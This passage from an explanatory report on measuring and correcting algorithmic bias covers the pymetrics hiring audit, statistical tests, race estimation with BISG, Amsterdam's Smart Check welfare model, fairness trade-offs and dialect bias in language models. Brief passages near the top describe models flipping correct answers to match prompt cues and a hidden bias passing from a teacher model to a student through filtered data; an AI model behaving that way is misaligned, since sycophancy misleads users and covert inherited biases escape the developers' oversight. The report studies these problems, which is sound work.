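A model's preference between sentences also may not predict how it treats real people. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, language models favoured Black and female candidates, contrary to most stereotypes. Post-training or the wording of the task could affect such decisions more than it affects preferences between these sentence pairs.

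Some tendencies arise late in training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change a correct answer because of a cue in the prompt. This is "bias" in a different sense, since it doesn't involve groups of people. The share of answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in pretrained models to 57.7% after the first stage of post-training. An engineer therefore can't assume that every unwanted tendency in a model comes from pretraining.

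A model can also pick up a bias from another model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a "teacher" model passed a bias to a "student" through training examples, even though researchers had filtered out every explicit reference to it. Jürß and Liò tried to identify the topic of the hidden bias from the examples. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model was the teacher, but only 0.46 when they didn't. The lower score is the relevant one for a company that doesn't know where its training examples came from.

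"The data" can be too vague an answer. Ferrara criticises the common belief that bias originates in data, because it suggests that someone could simply remove it from there. Skewed labels, for instance, may come from the instructions a company gave its annotators. If so, hiring new annotators would not help.

### When a language model writes the pipeline

Language models now write much of the software that other models run in, including the code that chooses a model's features. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs for tasks such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Each request listed the features the language model could choose from, including sensitive ones such as race, sex and age, and irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

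When asked for a machine-learning pipeline, the language models wrote code that used a given sensitive feature about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when asked for explicit if-then rules. They did not include every feature on the list. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive features in its pipelines but only 11% of the irrelevant ones.

A general instruction to avoid biased code had little effect. Explicitly forbidding sensitive features and asking the language model to reason step by step worked best, but pipelines still used these features more often than if-then rules did. When Bui and colleagues showed language models finished code and asked whether it used a sensitive feature, the models were about equally accurate for pipelines and if-then rules, so a failure to recognise such features doesn't seem to explain the difference.

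The study measured a risk of bias, since the researchers did not train the pipelines or check their decisions. Some features they counted as sensitive may also be defensible in context, such as age in a model that predicts insurance charges. They did not test for proxies.

This source of bias is easier to find than most because the features appear by name in the code. A reviewer who reads the call centre's program can see "sex" in the list of features and ask why it is there.

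## Can testing from the outside reveal the bias?

Applicants and regulators usually can't read a vendor's code, but they can still *audit* the system, which means testing it systematically for disparities. The system's owner can do the same. An auditor can collect real decisions and compare selection rates or error rates between groups, or run counterfactual tests, which change only the protected attribute to see whether the decision changes.

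Researchers can run counterfactual tests without the cooperation of the organisation they are testing. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, varying details such as the applicant's name. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

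But the auditor needs an input to change, and a model that scores people on how they play computer games has no name to swap. A model that never receives race or sex gives the same answer whatever the auditor writes in those fields, even if it relies heavily on proxies for them. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that lending algorithms typically exclude race and sex. For such systems, auditors have to compare outcomes.

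### When the total looks fair

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Finance job | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1 |

Each job falls far below the four-fifths threshold, but an auditor who saw only the totals would find perfect equality.

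The hiring firm pymetrics uses games to measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its own database. Pymetrics labelled applicants who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend". The researchers treat that label as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

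Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had also pooled the data in an earlier analysis and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a ratio for each position. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 14.7%. If the models for those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants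 would have gone forward.

In an interview with Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a warehouse-and-finance example like the one above and says it is roughly the pattern they found. But the study found adverse impact against white applicants at only 4 positions, compared with 82 for Black applicants. Opposite biases that cancel out therefore probably explain less of the masking than dilution, in which large gaps at some positions are averaged with small gaps at many others.

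### Separating disparities from luck

Some positions will show a low ratio by chance. The researchers checked for this with a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The call centre's selection rates of 80% and 60% give a z of about 1 with ten applicants in each group and almost 10 with 1,000 in each, although the impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

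A test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce many false alarms if an auditor runs it hundreds of times. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the m results by p-value (the probability that luck alone would produce a gap that large), smallest first. It then finds the last result, at rank k, whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m, and flags that result and every result before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

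The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of 772, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, out of 748. It probably discarded some real disparities too, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to a regulator who investigates a single employer. Even after the correction, the gaps will tend to look slightly too large, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and doing best is partly luck.

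About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, in some cases because employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants because the others had too few applicants who reported their race. They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, which is reasonable because the untested positions can only add to the total. But the share of untested positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%.

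These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to debias every model it builds. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A constraint that works on a vendor's own data may not hold for the people who apply, but Bommasani and colleagues did not establish what caused the disparities.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

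Because the records covered many employers, the researchers could also follow individuals from one application to the next. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, although that is only about 21 people. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions, and one in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

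The applications were far from independent. Every position used the same 12 core games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, so some people who applied to two employers got the same score at both.

In Kline and colleagues' fictitious applications, by contrast, rejections by different employers looked statistically independent. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the repeated rejections result from employers sharing one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and separate employers might well reject the same weak applicant. The pymetrics records contained no independent measure of applicants' quality.

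In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics put a random sample of applicants through its other models, and 939 people ended up with scores from 495 models. Each of them received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants would have had to apply to about 25 related positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An audit that only compares groups would miss this harm, since the people rejected everywhere they apply may come from any group.

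### How many people a test needs

Few auditors have four million records. Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which puts the impact ratio exactly at four-fifths. The formula in Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the number of people the auditor needs from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389 people per group for the ten-point gap, and 99 if the rates are 40% and 60%. Even with about 390 people in each group, one audit in five would miss the ten-point gap. With 30 in each, the test would detect it only about 12% of the time. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample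 size is small*, concluded that significance tests are of limited value in such cases because their power is low.

The problem gets worse when auditors combine several attributes, for example to check how a system treats older Black women. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and two disability categories make 60 subgroups. To get 390 people in each, an auditor needs 23,400 applicants if they divide evenly. If a subgroup makes up 0.5% of applicants, the auditor needs 78,000 applicants to find 390 of its members. The average pymetrics position had fewer than 90 applications from people who had reported being Black.

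Bommasani and colleagues analyzed race and sex together. This left about 660 positions with enough data on Black women, and 8.5% of those had adverse impact against Black women. The positions with adverse impact received 43.8% of Black women's applications, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of that difference may arise because each subgroup is compared with the highest selection rate among a larger number of groups.

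Estimating error rates requires even larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people tested. If 10% of the 400 patients in a group have a disease, the rate at which a model misses cases in that group is based on just 40 people.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in subgroups of different sizes. Its method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the point at which a group is too small for any result to be conclusive. For example, if a system rejects half of all applicants, three applicants from one group will all be rejected by chance one time in eight, so even a 100% rejection rate in that group isn't conclusive evidence of bias.

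*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore recommends that auditors describe such groups as unresolved rather than free of bias. That would have been the right description for the twelve TikTok clips whose language the software couldn't identify. Auditors can collect more data or merge similar groups, but merging can again hide one subgroup's disparity in an average. They can also use other evidence, such as the features the system uses and the organisation's documented practices.

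Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in each case. They tested this on artificial medical data in which they knew the cause of every disparity. Their diagnostic tool identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases when it had the correct list of proxies. With the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no warning.

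### When nobody recorded race

In many cases, US credit law prohibits lenders from recording applicants' race. The usual method of estimating it from surnames and addresses, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), relies on census figures. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes the calculation, which amounts to:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(surname given race) × P(race given place)

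The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". If a neighbourhood is 25% Black and 75% white, and a surname is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the two products are 0.25 × 3 and 0.75 × 1. These are equal, so a resident with that surname has a 50% chance of being Black.

Suppose 100 residents with that surname apply for loans and, as predicted, 50 are Black and 50 are white. The lender approves 25 of the Black applicants (50%) and 40 of the white applicants (80%). An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race can count each applicant as half Black and half white, which is a common way to use BISG. Both groups then appear to have a 65% approval rate, which hides the gap of 30 percentage points even though the estimates of race were exactly right. Other surnames and neighbourhoods predict race more accurately, so some of the gap will usually remain across a whole dataset.

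*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method understates the disparity whenever one group does worse than the other at every combination of surname and place. In North Carolina voter records, where people report their own race, the actual gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG method estimated it at 24.1. The paper's own method estimated it at 48.5. That method assumes that a surname does not help predict the outcome once race, place and other recorded characteristics are known, which would be false if a lender discriminated by name.

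Similarly, in lending, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG substantially understated racial disparities in approvals of small-business loans. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the disparities as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race estimated from images, so both figures are estimates.

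BISG makes more errors for some groups than for others. According to *STRATA* (2025), it often classes people from racial minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes reports that it is less accurate for younger people. Such errors can distort efforts to correct bias as well as measurements of it. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators used self-reported race instead of BISG, lending to Black borrowers would increase but would also shift towards affluent areas. The method may soon spread further, since Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering it.

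### What each kind of access allows

How much auditors can find out also depends on what the organisation gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between *black-box* access, which lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs, *white-box* access to the model's internal numbers, and *outside-the-box* access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Records of real decisions are another kind of evidence.

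| What the auditor has | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to query the system | Counterfactual tests and comparisons on chosen cases | Which component caused a disparity, and who applies in practice |
| The full model | Studying and editing its internal workings | Why the developer chose the label, and what people do with the scores |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for each job and group, and error rates if the records include outcomes | What the system would do with a new case |
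| Training data and documentation | Tracing a disparity to the sampling, the label or a design choice | The system's actual decisions |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be allowed to query the system, because querying produces concrete evidence about that system and works for any type of model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes how auditors can save effort by stopping their queries once the evidence is strong enough. If the system provides confidence scores, the auditor can use them as well as the decisions, but testing the scores is only a substitute for testing the decisions.

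Querying a system has limits that more queries won't necessarily overcome. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only query a system can't test its components separately, and that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) cites a proof that for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy for choosing queries can do better than picking cases at random. The system in use may also differ from the one the auditor tested. The paper's own results show that larger audits leave less room for such a difference but do not rule it out, which is a reason to keep checking real decisions after an audit.

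Records of real decisions can also mislead if they are incomplete. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, including one that predicted whether people on parole would reoffend. The true gap between Black and white people in that model's predictions was 7 percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, the model appeared to disadvantage the wrong group. Missing features also caused errors, usually by making large disparities look smaller.

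The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones and that organisations can share without exposing anyone's details. Records from one generator suggested equal treatment however large the real disparity was. Simple counts for each group were much more reliable, even after the researchers had added random noise to protect privacy. (All the simulated auditors knew everyone's race and true outcome, which real auditors often don't.)

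In one case, counts alone were enough to detect a disparity. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the fraud-detection algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Institute had tables of the algorithm's past decisions and errors by group, but it did not have the features and could not query the model. The Institute's analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. The tables could not have shown which feature or label was responsible for the disparity.

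The researchers who studied pymetrics had far better access than most outsiders. They had real decisions, the features from the games and a company willing to rerun its models. But they did not see how pymetrics had developed those models or how well the scores predicted performance at work. So although they found adverse impact at 82 positions, they could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that met the same business need.

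## Why do corrected systems become biased again?

Pymetrics trained its models under a constraint against adverse impact, yet adverse impact still appeared among real applicants. Engineers test a correction on particular records with a particular measure of fairness, so it can fail later when the system is used on different people or somebody applies a different measure. Both problems arose with Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. The case is unusually well documented because the city let outsiders examine most of its work.

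### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's caseworkers refer suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to have a model take over the initial screening so that it could investigate fewer people and be right more often.

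Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the model and its documentation, and the city handed them over immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that people can read, much like the lender's ten-feature formula. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and set it to flag anyone who scored above 0.56.

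The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Experts reviewed the flagged applications to see which deserved investigation. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

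These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the *false positive share*, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse calculated other measures for the same model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
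| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That measure can show equality even when people with sound applications face unequal risks of being flagged. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have fully met the city's standard of equality. But the false positive rate, which is the share of sound applications that are flagged, would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones.

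### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the nationality gap by *reweighting*, which makes some training records count more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 50 of each kind. A common version of the method divides that expected number by the actual one:

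| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |

During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as usual. After weighting, each group contains 50 records of each kind, so a feature that predicted the label only because it revealed nationality no longer helps the model predict it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

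Reweighting doesn't require anyone to know why the groups differed. Caseworkers might have judged non-Western applicants more harshly or investigated the wrong sample of them, or the two groups might really have made mistakes at different rates. The weights are the same in each case. This makes the method easy to use, but it also means the correction fits the balance of one set of records and may be too strong or too weak for another.

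The retrained model seemed to work at first. When the city tested it, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, its public description of Smart Check, the city claimed that the system treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

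But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still at a disadvantage, and full-time parents fared worse than before relative to everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### What happened in the pilot

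In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot that November. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

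More than half of the training records were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. This difference probably explains the excess of flags, because a threshold that suits the training data will flag too many beneficiaries. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

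A change in population might explain the nationality reversal. The training records covered people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered all new applicants. If nationality was less closely linked to the label among new applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected. But the gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex. Unless the second reversal was chance, something other than the reweighting must have contributed.

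Human judgement could have contributed, since a flag counts as wrong only if a reviewer says so, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If reviewers were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those applicants' flags would count as mistakes, and Dutch applicants would appear to be wrongly flagged more often. That would fit both the pilot and the caseworkers' own record. It would not explain why the experts who reviewed the first test found the opposite pattern, though their decisions had no consequences for applicants, which may have affected their judgement.

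The difference between men and women could be real, but it could also be partly luck if the numbers are small. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A share 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, which gives a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual 1.96 cut-off for statistical significance. With shares of 20% and 24.4%, the same 22% gap would give a z-score of about 2.1 and count as significant.

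Totals for each group can't distinguish between these explanations of the reversal. To tell them apart, the city would have needed to try several thresholds on the pilot applicants' scores and have a second set of reviewers judge the same applications without knowing anyone's sex or nationality.

The earlier success is also somewhat uncertain. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it couldn't recreate its original split of the records into training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though Lighthouse judged the results substantively the same.

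### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even if the pilot had preserved the city's result, the model could still have been biased by another measure. Lighthouse found that as the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and removing wrongful flags from the non-Dutch group tends to make the remaining flags even more reliable.

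Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links the measures. The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that really has the outcome the model predicts. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. The *miss rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. For any group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

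Suppose a model has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the model flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. That is 150 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, the model correctly flags 210 of the 300 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 13%. The call centre's figures follow the same pattern, with equal precision and equal miss rates but false positive rates of 10% and 27%.

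If two groups have different base rates, and the model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each, then precision, the false positive rate and the miss rate cannot all be the same for both groups. All three can match if the base rates are equal, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags, with exceptions for equal base rates and perfect prediction.

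This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, answered ProPublica by showing that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of the white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The theorem doesn't establish which measure a court should care about, and it treats the base rates as given, even though uneven policing can distort them.

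Lighthouse overstates the theorem when it says that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose the model in the earlier example had started worse for the first group, correctly flagging 300 people and wrongly flagging 200. An engineer adds a better feature, and the model now correctly flags 350 people in that group and wrongly flags 150, while the second group's results don't change.

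| | First group, before | First group, after | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 30% | 13% |

The gaps in precision, miss rate and false positive rate all shrink, while the gap in the share flagged stays the same. The engineer can't close every gap completely. Trade-offs are harder to avoid when nobody improves the model's information and a correction only moves mistakes from one group to another.

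Small gaps may also be acceptable. If base rates are 50% and 40%, a model with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups has a precision of 87.5% in one and 82.4% in the other, a gap of about five points. If the second base rate is 30%, the gap grows to 12.5 points. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners are often comfortable with differences of a few points. It found, with support from experiments on five real datasets, that many possible models can keep all three measures within such a tolerance, even when base rates differ moderately. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows mathematically that the impossibility "degrades smoothly" as the requirements loosen. A very tight tolerance still requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

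Passing a longer list of tests would not prove that a model is fair. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy every criterion on any finite list and still violate some other criterion. But their definition of a criterion covers almost any average that could differ between groups, including many whose differences nobody would call unfair. The proof therefore leaves open whether a model that passes the tests is doing anything wrong.

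Removing information about group membership from the features, the obvious remedy, makes them less predictive when base rates differ between groups. Features that carry no such information, neither overall nor among people with the same outcome, then can't predict the outcome at all. Removing only part of the information preserves some predictive power, but the loss grows with the difference in base rates.

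### When training removes only the open bias

Developers of language models usually try to correct bias in post-training, for example by having people rate answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. This has made openly racist answers much rarer. Researchers reach different conclusions about whether it also changes the associations behind those answers, depending on how they test for them.

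In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave each model texts in African American English and standard American English, many of them in pairs with the same meaning, and compared how strongly it linked the writers with adjectives such as "lazy" and "brilliant". No text mentioned race. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for speakers of African American English they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

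The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training with human feedback widened the gap between the models' open and hidden stereotypes. These models are several generations old, so the findings matter mainly as the first clear demonstration of the problem.

Bai and colleagues found a similar split with a test adapted from one psychologists use to measure how readily people associate groups with particular traits. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as pervasive implicit biases in models that had passed tests of open bias.

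Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI vendor Enkrypt AI, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts. Each prompt asked the model to choose between members of two groups for a role, fill in a blank, or finish a sentence. On fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, models refused 13.6% of those with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. They were more willing to link a privileged group with a good trait than a marginalised group with a bad one, although both can convey the same stereotype.

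A model's results on one bias test are a poor guide to how it will behave on another, as Kumar and colleagues' figures show. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the openly worded decisions but chose the stereotypical option in every one it answered. When finishing sentences, it refused under 2% and gave a stereotypical answer in 57% of those it answered. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models avoid stereotypes on open questions but not on indirect ones. Their figures are more mixed, because on this comparison the model was more biased when the question was open.

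In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard English. The researchers changed only whether the models rated each tweet alone or both together. The models generally rated the dialect version as less intelligent, polite and articulate. For one of them, DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap was 52% larger on average when it rated the two tweets together. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against one another is also asking it for side-by-side comparisons.

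The researchers then tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which half. When it was given both tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. As in Amsterdam, the correction worked best under the conditions used in training.

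Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they say contradicts Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues ran a different test. They asked models about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect a tweet was in. A model may have learned to describe a group favorably and still be biased against its dialect.

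Researchers have also looked for the associations inside models. Yahia and colleagues added noise to the word that names a group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped version. They then restored the original activations one location at a time to see where the preference returned. Activations copied from the same model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training had left the underlying representation largely intact. But these models were tiny by commercial standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

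One possible reason is that the tools used in training have the same bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters for cleaning training text disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also reports that *reward models*, which rate a language model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. Training guided by such scores is unlikely to teach a model to treat the dialect fairly.

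*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes beyond this evidence in arguing that post-training leaves in place biased associations that drive a model's decisions. The hiring tests in which models favoured Black and female candidates suggest that such associations don't always decide the outcome.

### Corrections that held

Some corrections have kept working when conditions changed. Researchers found the problem with the American health-care tool in one hospital's records, and replacing the cost label removed most of the disparity in the manufacturer's far larger set of records. Removing the internal directions for race and sex from language models still worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to their race.

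In both cases, the researchers found a specific part of the system that contributed to the disparity, changed it, and checked the result on cases unlike the ones that had led them to the repair. Amsterdam never established why its first model treated non-Western applicants worse, so it could not know whether the cause would persist in the pilot or whether its weights would still fit.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, also based their correction on a cause of the bias. They found that post-training had made models less likely to represent race in their early layers when the context was ambiguous, which probably kept their safeguards from being triggered. Making the models more aware of race reduced their bias on word-association tests, whereas in the hiring tests it was removing the information that worked. A correction that suits one task can evidently be wrong for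 another, even when it acts on the same concept in the same kind of model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers also reduces implicit bias, but only in some cases.

Bell and colleagues describe a different kind of success in public policy, in which Rodolfa and colleagues closed the gap in miss rates between groups in four applications without losing precision. A likely reason is that these programmes could help only a limited number of people, so precision mattered only among the highest-ranked cases. The engineers did not have to locate the source of the disparity, because they could search many models for one that was precise and had similar miss rates across groups.

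All of these results come from recorded or constructed cases, and Amsterdam's correction also looked successful at that stage. The city measured the gaps by sex and nationality again once the model was handling real applications, which is how it found that the correction had not worked.

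## If many models are equally accurate, can one choose a fairer one?

By comparing many models, engineers have closed gaps in miss rates in public programmes without losing precision. This can work because many models can be equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently, which is called *model multiplicity*. If one model's mistakes fall mainly on one group, another may make just as many mistakes but spread them more evenly.

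### Where the many models come from

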